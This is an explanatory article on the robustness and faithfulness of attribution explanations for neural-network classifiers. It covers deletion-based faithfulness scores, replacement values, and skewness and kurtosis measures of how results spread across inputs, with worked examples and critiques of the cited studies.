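# Robustness of attribution explanations for individual inputs, and its relation to average faithfulness scores

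## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust on a single input?

An attribution explanation gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a time step, a number for how much it contributed to one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Researchers developed these explanations because people cannot read how a deep neural network reaches an answer from the very large number of parameters it learns from data. The procedure that produces the numbers is called an attribution method. The full set of numbers for one input is called an attribution map or, for images, a saliency map or heatmap.

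Researchers use "robust" in two senses. Some mean that a method works on nearly every input, while others mean that the attribution map for one input changes little when the input changes slightly. A method can have either property without the other.

### Scores, maps and the methods behind them

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which return a score for each class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat this score as the probability that the input belongs to that class. They illustrate attribution with a model that predicts flu from a patient's symptoms. Sneezing and headache receive positive attribution scores because they are evidence for flu, and "no fatigue" receives a negative one because it is evidence against flu.

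The common methods in this literature are post-hoc, meaning that they probe a trained model from the outside or through its internal signals, without changing it. Ante-hoc approaches instead build a model that is interpretable from the start. Most of these post-hoc methods need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, because a contribution is only meaningful relative to a reference. For images, the baseline is often a black image.

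The gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a feature changes, is a poor measure of the feature's contribution wherever the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the entire output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

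*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also relies on a reference input. DeepLIFT measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the actual input and the reference, then propagates these differences through the network to the input features in a single backward pass.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does not need access to the model's internals. It switches off random parts of the input, for instance by greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients form the map.

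Four further methods approximate Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players, here the features. To compute them exactly, one starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so Shapley value sampling uses a random selection of them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which chooses the weights in LIME's regression so that it yields Shapley values. The same paper introduced DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. The widely used software library Captum implements DeepSHAP by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, according to its *Algorithm Descriptions*.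 GradientSHAP takes gradients at random points between a slightly noisy copy of the input and various baselines, multiplies them by the distance from the baseline, and averages the results. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) equates GradientSHAP with "expected gradients", the extension of Integrated Gradients that *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposed.

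Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works only on convolutional networks, the classic architecture for images. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to some visual pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, so users stretch it to cover the image.

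These methods often disagree about the same prediction, sometimes even when none of them has gone wrong. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, while the Shapley rule credits half to each. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Disagreement between two maps therefore does not by itself show which one to distrust, and finding out requires a test against the model.

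### Faithfulness and the deletion test

The property to test is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation looks sensible but does not reflect what the model did, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

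Looking at a heatmap cannot show whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap covers the bird. This is equally consistent with a sound model and a faithful map, or with a model that relied on the background and a map that failed to show it, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on the evaluation of explanations. An odd-looking heatmap is just as ambiguous, since either the model or the attribution method may be at fault.

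Researchers therefore test the map by changing the input. In a deletion test, they corrupt the features that the map ranks highest, run the model again, and record how far its score falls. If the prediction depended on those features, the score should fall a lot. They can also corrupt the lowest-ranked features, which should barely change the score. They usually repeat this over a dataset and report the average. One weakness of the test is that a corrupted image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

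### Four series and one average

Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, show that average scores can conceal how well an explanation method does on individual inputs. Their artificial dataset consists of 500-step time series made from slow sine waves, with two 100-step blocks of faster oscillation inserted at random places in each. The task is to decide whether the frequencies of the two blocks add up to more or less than 60. The evidence for the right answer is in the inserted blocks, so one can check whether an attribution map highlights them.

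They then applied DeepSHAP to a trained classifier. For every series, they ranked the points with positive attribution scores, replaced the top 15% of them with random noise, and computed the score drop, which is the fall in the predicted class's score as a share of the original score. The mean score drop was 0.66, which looks respectable given that only a small share of the points were replaced.

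Of the four series that Wei and colleagues display, however, the score falls substantially for two and hardly changes for the others. In the two series whose scores fall, the highest-ranked points cluster inside the fast oscillation. In the other two, they are scattered along the whole series, which suggests that DeepSHAP did not identify what the classifier was using.

The mean does not show how much the result varies between inputs. It would be 0.66 if every series lost 66% of its score, but also if 66 series out of 100 lost their whole score and 34 lost nothing. In the first case every map is moderately informative, while in the second about a third of the maps highlight nothing that affects the score.

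Four hand-picked series show that failures occur, but measuring how common they are requires the distribution of score drops over the whole dataset, which Wei and colleagues summarise by its skewness and kurtosis. They also concede that a small drop can have another cause, because an input far from the boundary between two classes may keep its score even after losing important points. In the displayed series, the scattered points make a failure of the map the more likely cause, but a small drop alone would not establish it.

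### Why the single case matters

Whether the spread matters depends on who is using the map. An engineer choosing an attribution method for a whole project can reasonably begin with the average. Wei and colleagues describe a different user, a clinician with one patient who may have heart disease. A model has classified the patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the clinician wants to know which parts of it the model relied on. The clinician can't learn this from an average over the patient population. If the patient resembles the two series on which DeepSHAP failed, the map may highlight irrelevant heartbeats without looking wrong.

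Ribeiro and colleagues had made a related distinction between trusting a model enough to deploy it and trusting one prediction enough to act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg applied this distinction to explanations. They expect every attribution method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they consider it hopeless to search for a method that is faithful everywhere. One alternative they propose is to establish with some confidence whether an explanation is faithful in a particular region of inputs, or for one input. A method could then be used where it is faithful, even if it fails elsewhere.

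The spread of score drops gives the clinician a failure rate, and a method that fails on 2% of recordings deserves more confidence than one that fails on 34%. But the clinician cannot tell from the spread whether this patient's recording is among the 2%.

### Two meanings of robustness

Wei and colleagues call a method robust if, on all or at least most inputs in a dataset, it identifies the data the model used. A plainer name for this property is consistency across inputs, and deletion tests measure it.

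The older use of the word, map stability, comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who require in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that similar inputs receive similar explanations. To measure it, one perturbs a single input slightly, recomputes the map and compares the two maps. In one of their examples, an image classifier assigned a photograph to the class "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the class was the same and the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked markedly different. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) narrows the definition by counting two inputs as similar only if they lie close together and the model's raw score for the predicted class is nearly the same for both.

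The terminology in this literature can be confusing. Dembinsky and colleagues list map stability under "continuity" and use "consistency" for whether a method returns the same map when run repeatedly, which is a concern for methods such as LIME that draw random samples. The software by Kokhlikyan and colleagues has separate measures for faithfulness and stability. Infidelity measures the mismatch between attribution scores and actual changes in the model's output, while maximum sensitivity measures the largest relative change in the map under small perturbations.

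An invented example shows how much the two properties can differ. Suppose a classifier uses a patient's heart rate and two blood markers, A and B. It computes its disease score from marker A alone if the heart rate is below 100 beats per minute, and from marker B alone otherwise. The record also contains an admission number, which the classifier ignores. All patients in the dataset have a heart rate near 100, raised values of both markers, and a score of 0.9. Replacing the marker in use with a normal value lowers the score to 0.1.

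One attribution method puts all its weight on the admission number, whatever the input. Its map never changes, so it is perfectly stable, but it is wrong for every patient, and the score drop is always zero. A second method puts all its weight on whichever marker the classifier is using. This is correct for every patient and gives a score drop of 0.89 each time, so the method is perfectly consistent across inputs. But when a patient's heart rate moves from 99.9 to 100.1, the map switches from marker A to marker B while the score stays at 0.9. This correct map counts as unstable even under the stricter definition in *Rethinking Robustness*.

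*ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may well use entirely different features, and correct explanations have to differ accordingly. The argument for treating instability as a fault rests on an assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Where that holds, an attribution map that changes sharply between similar inputs while the output stays the same must be unfaithful for at least one of them. The invented classifier violates this assumption, and how often real networks do so is an empirical question.

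Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt that there is one right way to explain an erratic model. They think it reasonable for a map used in debugging to include every influence on the output, even the unstable ones. A map used to learn about the phenomenon behind the data should keep to features that the model uses steadily near the input. The clinician's question about one recording is closer to debugging, and the clinician could answer it with a map that is correct but unstable. Stability matters once the clinician wants to apply the same explanation to a second recording of the same patient, taken a minute later with slightly different noise.

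## How does a deletion test produce an average faithfulness score?

DeepSHAP's mean score drop of 0.66 was measured at only one level of corruption, the top 15% of the positively scored points. The ranking of two methods at that level can reverse at 50%. A full deletion test therefore repeats the corruption at many levels and combines the results into one number.

### From a map to a curve

Wei and colleagues took their test from Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. As with the four series, the researchers rank the features with positive attribution scores and replace the top k percent of them with random noise. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which matches the scale of their normalised data. They then run the classifier on the corrupted input, X̄, and compare the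 result with that for the original input, X:

score drop = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

Here S is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original input, even if it predicts another class after corruption. The score drop cannot exceed 1 because a probability cannot be negative. The drop itself can be negative, because corruption sometimes removes evidence against the original class or adds evidence for it. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the score drop is −0.1.

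Turbé and colleagues repeat this for k = 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 and 100. At each level, they average the score drop over all inputs. They plot this mean against the share of the input corrupted, and the area under the curve is the average faithfulness score. If the map ranks the right features first, the curve rises steeply at the start and the area is large.

The horizontal axis shows a fraction of all features, while k is a percentage of only those with positive scores. If a method gives positive scores to 30% of a time series, its curve therefore stops at 0.3, where k reaches 100. Turbé and colleagues extend the curve horizontally from its last point to 1, so a method that achieves a score drop of 0.9 with few points keeps that value along the rest of the axis.

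The test uses only the order of the attribution scores, not their size. Turbé and colleagues checked separately whether the sizes are meaningful by comparing the share of positive attribution they had corrupted with the resulting fall in the model's score. The two did not match for any of the six methods they tried. A time step with an attribution of 0.1 usually matters more than one with 0.05, but it does not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

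### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with many classes processes three inputs, and one attribution method explains each prediction. For simplicity, all features have positive attribution scores and the test uses four levels of corruption. The original probabilities are 0.90 for input A, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C. After corruption of the top 25% of features, they are 0.18, 0.64 and 0.66. The table gives the score drops at every level.

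| Share corrupted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Input B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Input C | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

With the points joined by straight lines, the area under each curve is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two edges. For input B, the area is 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.40. The mean of the three areas and the area under the mean curve are also 0.40.

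The two calculations agree here because all three inputs have the same positions on the horizontal axis. In Wei and colleagues' test, the positions differ because a method may mark 30% of one series as positive and 60% of another. They plot the mean score drop against the mean share corrupted, so the area under their curve may differ from the mean of the individual areas.

Input C gets an area of 0.10 although its map is useless until the last step. At 100% the whole input is gone, so every map would produce the same score drop. Even a random ranking therefore gets some area, and an average faithfulness score means little without a random ranking's score on the same model and data. For a transformer that Turbé and colleagues trained on their artificial time series, a random ranking scored 0.407. KernelSHAP did worse, at 0.362, while GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling both reached 0.943.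 On electrocardiograms, with a convolutional network, the random ranking scored only 0.047 and the best method, DeepSHAP, scored 0.465. A score of 0.40 would therefore be no better than chance for the transformer on the artificial time series, but close to the best for the convolutional network on electrocardiograms.

### AOPC and its relatives

Other versions of the test differ in what they remove and how they summarize the result. In the table, s is the model's score for the predicted class, and "top k" means the k features that the map ranks highest.

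| Measure | Calculation | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | mean of s(input) − s(input without top k) over all steps | higher |
| AOPC, least relevant first | the same, removing the lowest-ranked features | lower |
| Deletion area | area under s(input without top k) | lower |
| Insertion area | area under s(top k only) | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | s(input) − s(input without selected features) | higher |
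| Sufficiency | s(input) − s(selected features only) | lower |

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Samek and colleagues developed it for images in 2017. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them one after another with random values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the score for one image with L removal steps as

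AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k squares)], summed from k = 0 to L.

Unlike the score drop, AOPC does not divide by the original score. In the worked example, input A's score is 0.72 below its original value after each of the four steps, so its AOPC is (0 + 4 × 0.72) / 5 ≈ 0.58. Inputs B and C have AOPCs of 0.32 and about 0.10, and the mean of the three is 0.33. The scores of confident predictions can fall further, so these predictions weigh more heavily in AOPC than in an average of normalised score drops.

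An insertion test instead starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked features first. This is closely related to deleting the least relevant features first, because deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of a video produces the same video as restoring the highest-ranked 70%. *READ* (2026), a paper on video attribution, therefore reports insertion and most-relevant-first deletion but not least-relevant-first deletion.

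Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text, where an explanation is often a selection of words. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the selected words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain. For an attribution map, the selection is the highest-ranked words. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures and averaged them over selections of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

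Turbé and colleagues combine both ends of the ranking in an F1 score. Let T be the area for the top features, as defined above, and B the area when the lowest-ranked positive features go first. A good map has a high T and a low B, so they combine T with 1 − B:

F1 = T(1 − B) / (T + (1 − B))

They describe this as a harmonic mean, but the formula in the 2023 paper lacks the factor of 2 that the harmonic mean of two numbers has in its numerator. Wei and colleagues print the same formula. As printed, the score cannot exceed 0.5, and the highest value in the 2023 results is 0.303. The omission does not affect the ranking of methods, but a reader who assumes the scale runs from 0 to 1 may mistake 0.3 for a poor result.

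Methods that score well on the area mostly also score well on F1, but the best method on one measure is not always the best on the other. For the convolutional network on the artificial data, Shapley value sampling had the larger area (0.757 against 0.717 for DeepSHAP), while DeepSHAP had the higher F1 score (0.284 against 0.276).

### When the corrupted input is strange

All these scores assume that the model's output changes because the model has lost evidence. But the output may also change because the corrupted input looks unlike the training data, which is called the out-of-distribution problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) found in *F-Fidelity* that a plain deletion score sometimes rated completely random explanations above explanations that matched the known evidence. A possible reason is that deletion guided by a random map scatters black pixels over the whole image and breaks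 up every texture, whereas deletion guided by a good map removes one compact region and leaves the rest looking natural.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each corrupted image was from its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the internal representations of ResNet50, a common image classifier. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, as expected given that insertion starts from an image made only of replacement values. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the image was still fairly normal. This is a reason to prefer deletion to insertion, provided that the replacement really removes information.

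The values that replace deleted pixels in a deletion test are often not neutral to the network. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made up entirely of replacement values, it still confidently predicted a class for most types of replacement. A network may treat a plain grey or black area as evidence for a class, even though people see it as empty.

### Retraining, noisy training and fine-tuning

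The oldest of the main remedies is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image in both the training and test sets, train a new model on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the shift in the data. The review also notes that ROAR has been limited to small-scale use because every point on the curve requires retraining the model.

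Retraining is also a problem because it produces a different model, which, Turbé and colleagues object, need not use the same features as the original. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak, although the feet would do equally well. A faithful map highlights the beak, but once the beak is removed, the new model learns to use the feet and accuracy hardly falls. ROAR would therefore give the map a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method always marks the outline of the object, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which the new model can learn to recognise birds. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage, following earlier work by Rong and colleagues.

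A more basic limitation of ROAR, for the clinician with one recording, is that it doesn't score individual maps. Its result is the accuracy of a model trained on thousands of inputs, each altered according to its own map.

Turbé and colleagues instead change how they train the original model. They replace a random share of each time series, between 0 and 80%, with the same kind of noise they later use in the deletion test, in blocks of one to seven consecutive steps. Because the model has already been trained on corrupted inputs, the test needs no second model. The test also yields a score drop for every individual input, which Wei and colleagues needed to analyze the spread.

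Turbé and colleagues probably go too far when they conclude that a fall in score can then no longer be due to a shift in the data. In their artificial dataset, the evidence lies in stretches of 100 steps. Deletion guided by a good map removes one whole stretch and leaves everything around it intact, which short random blocks will seldom do. The remedy also can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained.

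F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, is designed for existing models. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy, or train it a little further, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. The choice of missing parts does not depend on any explanation, so the copy can't learn to recognize a bird from the shape of the removed region, and the same copy can be used to test all attribution methods. During the test, they remove a random portion of the highest-ranked features, never exceeding the amount removed during fine-tuning. For example, if the limit is 10% and an input has 1,000 features, they can remove at most 100, so they remove a random quarter of an explanation that consists of 400 features.

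To test whether this works, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They took maps from established methods and replaced increasing proportions of each map with noise, assuming that a noisier map is a worse one. A sound test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. They measured this with a rank correlation. When the highest-ranked features are deleted first, −1 means the correct order and +1 means a complete reversal.

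| Images and maps | Plain deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, plain deletion and ROAR both ranked the maps in nearly reverse order, rating the noisiest best. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. All three tests recovered the correct order almost perfectly when they removed the lowest-ranked features first, so the errors came from removing the highest-ranked features first.

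On two text datasets, by contrast, plain deletion did as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models' greater tolerance for missing words. Before choosing a test, they recommend a quick check of how far the model's accuracy falls when random parts of the input are removed. If it barely falls, plain deletion is enough.

The objection to ROAR still partly applies to F-Fidelity, because the fine-tuned copy is no longer the model that made the prediction. But the copy should be closer to the original than a model trained from scratch. F-Fidelity uses the same copy for every map, so it could in principle score a single input, although Zheng and colleagues report results for whole datasets.

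### What to put in place of a removed feature

The replacement value can decide which method scores best, even for a simple linear model. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is x₁ = 10, x₂ = 1. If removal means setting a feature to zero, removing x₁ lowers the output by 10 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3, so a map should rank x₁ first. If removal means adding random noise of the same size to either feature, noise in x₂ changes the output three times as much as noise in x₁, so a map should rank x₂ first. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the best possible methods under zero replacement take the feature's value into account, as Integrated Gradients does. Under added noise, the best methods report only the gradient.

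For deep networks, Picard and colleagues had to rely on experiments. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and repeated the deletion test with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, fixed colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they do not count this in its favour, because they think insertion mainly identifies the maps that most quickly make a very strange image less strange, whatever the replacement.

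One study found that none of the existing replacements removed information without making the image strange. Filling the gap with a realistic background fails when the model uses the background. If a model recognises huskies by the snow around them, the filling tool replaces snow with more snow and the evidence stays in place. The study proposes an artificial image, computed separately for each model, that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gives a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image normal than the other replacements do.

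In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed image patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation and so needed no replacement value. They measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence as patches were removed, where lower is better.

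| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are nearly equal throughout and their confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the columns is more informative. With black patches, the best method is barely distinguishable from a random ranking, so someone who had run only that test might have concluded that all the maps were worthless. With attention masking, the same maps are clearly better than chance. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans,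 so the figures may differ for a stronger model.

In time series, the replacement value can affect which settings of the attribution method score best. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values with two baselines, zeros and the average training series, and scored the resulting maps with the test of Turbé and colleagues. The baseline made little difference in most combinations of dataset and classifier. But for the MiniRocket classifier on recordings of people lifting weights, zeros scored better under two kinds of replacement and the average series under two others. On another dataset, zeros scored better on Turbé's test, while the average series scored better on a test that combines insertion and deletion.

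Papadeas and colleagues left out the noisy training because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than neural networks. They suspect this omission caused the inconsistencies, but they did not test this by repeating the comparison with noisy training. If they are right, the test by Turbé and colleagues is dependable only for neural networks.

Papers differ in how they replace deleted pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of the dataset. It avoids black because black is the usual baseline of Integrated Gradients, and a method has an advantage when the test replaces pixels with that method's own baseline, as in the linear case. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. The average depends less on one arbitrary choice, but it hides any disagreement among the three.

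### Criteria that disagree

Even with the model, the input and the replacement value fixed, different measures can give the best score to different maps. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the model's score is 20. Switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three maps using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which here is the mean squared difference between the attribution scores and these four changes.

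| Top two features in the map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best on one measure, but the one that exactly predicts the effect of each individual feature is worst on the other two measures. This can happen because the features interact. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 alone changes the model's score little, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1.

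The example shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is necessarily wrong when they do, because an attribution map can be read in more than one way. It can mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features would be enough to produce it, or that each score predicts the effect of a change to the input. The appropriate reading depends on what the explanation is for.

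They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3, and frequent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting both would lower the score by 5.5. Correcting the heavy credit use and the late payments would lower it by 7, so a notice listing those two would score higher on a deletion test. That notice would also be more useful to an applicant whose credit use the lender had recorded wrongly, because the other gives them no reason to check the entry.

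## How can the spread of results across inputs be measured?

A deletion test already gives a score drop for every input, so measuring the spread takes no extra runs of the model. Researchers only need to keep the individual results and summarise them well.

### Ridge-line plots

Wei and colleagues keep the score drop of every test series (1,500 for the artificial dataset) at each of ten levels of corruption, from 5% to 95%. For each level, they turn the drops into a smooth curve with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed value and adds up the bumps. The curve is high where many inputs have similar score drops. A ridge-line plot stacks the ten curves vertically, with the score drop on a shared horizontal axis, and shows how the distribution moves as the corruption increases.

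Wei and colleagues describe four typical shapes.

| Shape | Where the score drops lie | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | most near 1, with a thin tail to the left | the method works on most inputs |
| B | most near 0 | the method fails on most inputs |
| C | a broad hump at middling values | the method has a moderate effect on many inputs |
| D | one hump near 0 and another near 1 | the method works on some inputs and fails on others |

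With a good method, the hills move to the right-hand edge at a low level of corruption. DeepSHAP's hills did this for the transformer on the artificial data, while KernelSHAP's stayed near 0. The plot also distinguishes shapes C and D, which can have the same mean.

Rare failures are harder to see. If a method fails completely on 3% of 1,500 series, those 45 series form a slight bump beside the peak formed by the rest. Whether the bump is visible depends partly on how much the researcher smooths the plot. The plot also treats each corruption level separately, so it does not show whether the series that fail at 15% corruption are the same ones that fail at 55%.

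### The skewness and kurtosis scores

To compare methods by number, Wei and colleagues compute two statistics at each level. Let m₂, m₃ and m₄ be the averages, over all inputs, of the second, third and fourth powers of the difference between an input's score drop and the mean score drop. Then

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

excess kurtosis = m₄ / m₂² − 3

Skewness measures asymmetry. Cubing a difference from the mean keeps its sign, so a few drops far below the mean make the skewness negative, as in shape A. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which are never negative, so extreme values on either side raise it. Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a normal distribution.

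Wei and colleagues plot both statistics against the level of corruption k, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and take areas under the curves from k = 0.05 to k = 1:

skewness score = 1 − area under the rescaled skewness curve

kurtosis score = area under the rescaled kurtosis curve

On both scores, higher is supposed to mean more robust. Before comparing methods, Wei and colleagues rescale the scores again across the six methods. They do not give the formula, but presumably they set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. If so, a score of 0 means that a method scored lowest of the six, not that it failed on every input, and dropping the worst method would change the scores of the others.

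### What the two scores measure

Both statistics divide by a power of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so neither depends on how widely the drops are spread or where they lie. Adding 0.3 to every drop, or dividing every drop by ten, leaves both unchanged. Wei and colleagues nevertheless interpret a higher kurtosis as a narrower spread. Three invented methods illustrate the consequences.

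| Method | Score drops | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0 | −1.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 on 97% of inputs, 0 on 3% | 0.97 | 0.17 | −5.5 | 28.4 |
| Feeble | 0.1 on 97% of inputs, 0 on 3% | 0.10 | 0.02 | −5.5 | 28.4 |

The all-or-nothing method has far better skewness and kurtosis than the even method, although its standard deviation is six times as large and it fails completely on 3% of inputs. Many users would still prefer it because its mean is much higher. But the feeble method, which hardly affects the prediction on any input, has the same skewness and kurtosis as the all-or-nothing method.

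Wei and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending looking at the two scores only if the average is satisfactory, which would rule out the feeble method. But repairing a method's failures can still make its scores worse. Suppose the drops are spread evenly between 0.95 and 1 on 97% of inputs and are 0 on the rest. The skewness is about −5.4. If someone improves the method so that the drops on the failing inputs are spread over the same range as the others, no drop gets smaller, but the skewness rises to 0 and the excess kurtosis falls to −1.2, both of which count as less robust. If every drop were exactly 1, both statistics would be undefined, because their formulas would divide zero by zero.

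Kurtosis mostly reflects outliers. *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* (Westfall, 2014) argues that kurtosis can be interpreted unambiguously only in terms of extreme values, and that it reveals almost nothing about the shape of the peak. For the all-or-nothing method, the 3% of inputs on which it fails account for more than 99.9% of m₄. Its high kurtosis therefore reflects rare, severe failures. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* (2008) warns that people easily mistake low kurtosis for high variance, although distributions with the same kurtosis can have different variances.

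Wei and colleagues' example of a robust distribution, shape A, has a skewness of −6.00 and an excess kurtosis of 36.75. A method that gave a score drop of 1 on 97.4% of inputs and 0 on the other 2.6% would have nearly the same values, −6.0 and 34. Drops of 0.9 and 0.7 in the same proportions would give the same result, so the figures don't show whether DeepSHAP had drops of 0 on some inputs, which a clinician would want to know.

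Skewness and kurtosis are also related. *Severe problems with kurtosis* (Vidmar and Vratanar, 2025) points out that kurtosis is always at least the square of the skewness plus 1. If the skewness is −6, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is therefore at least 34. When a method does well on both scores, its good kurtosis score is partly a consequence of its good skewness score.

When the scores disagree, kurtosis can be badly misleading, because it is the same for a distribution and its mirror image. A sharp peak at 0 with a few inputs near 1 has the same kurtosis as a sharp peak at 1 with a few inputs near 0. In Wei and colleagues' tests on the artificial data with different amounts of added noise, KernelSHAP had the lowest average faithfulness for all three types of network, but the highest kurtosis score for two of them, at 0.97 and 0.99. Wei and colleagues attribute these high scores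 to a peak around zero. KernelSHAP correctly ranked last on the skewness score.

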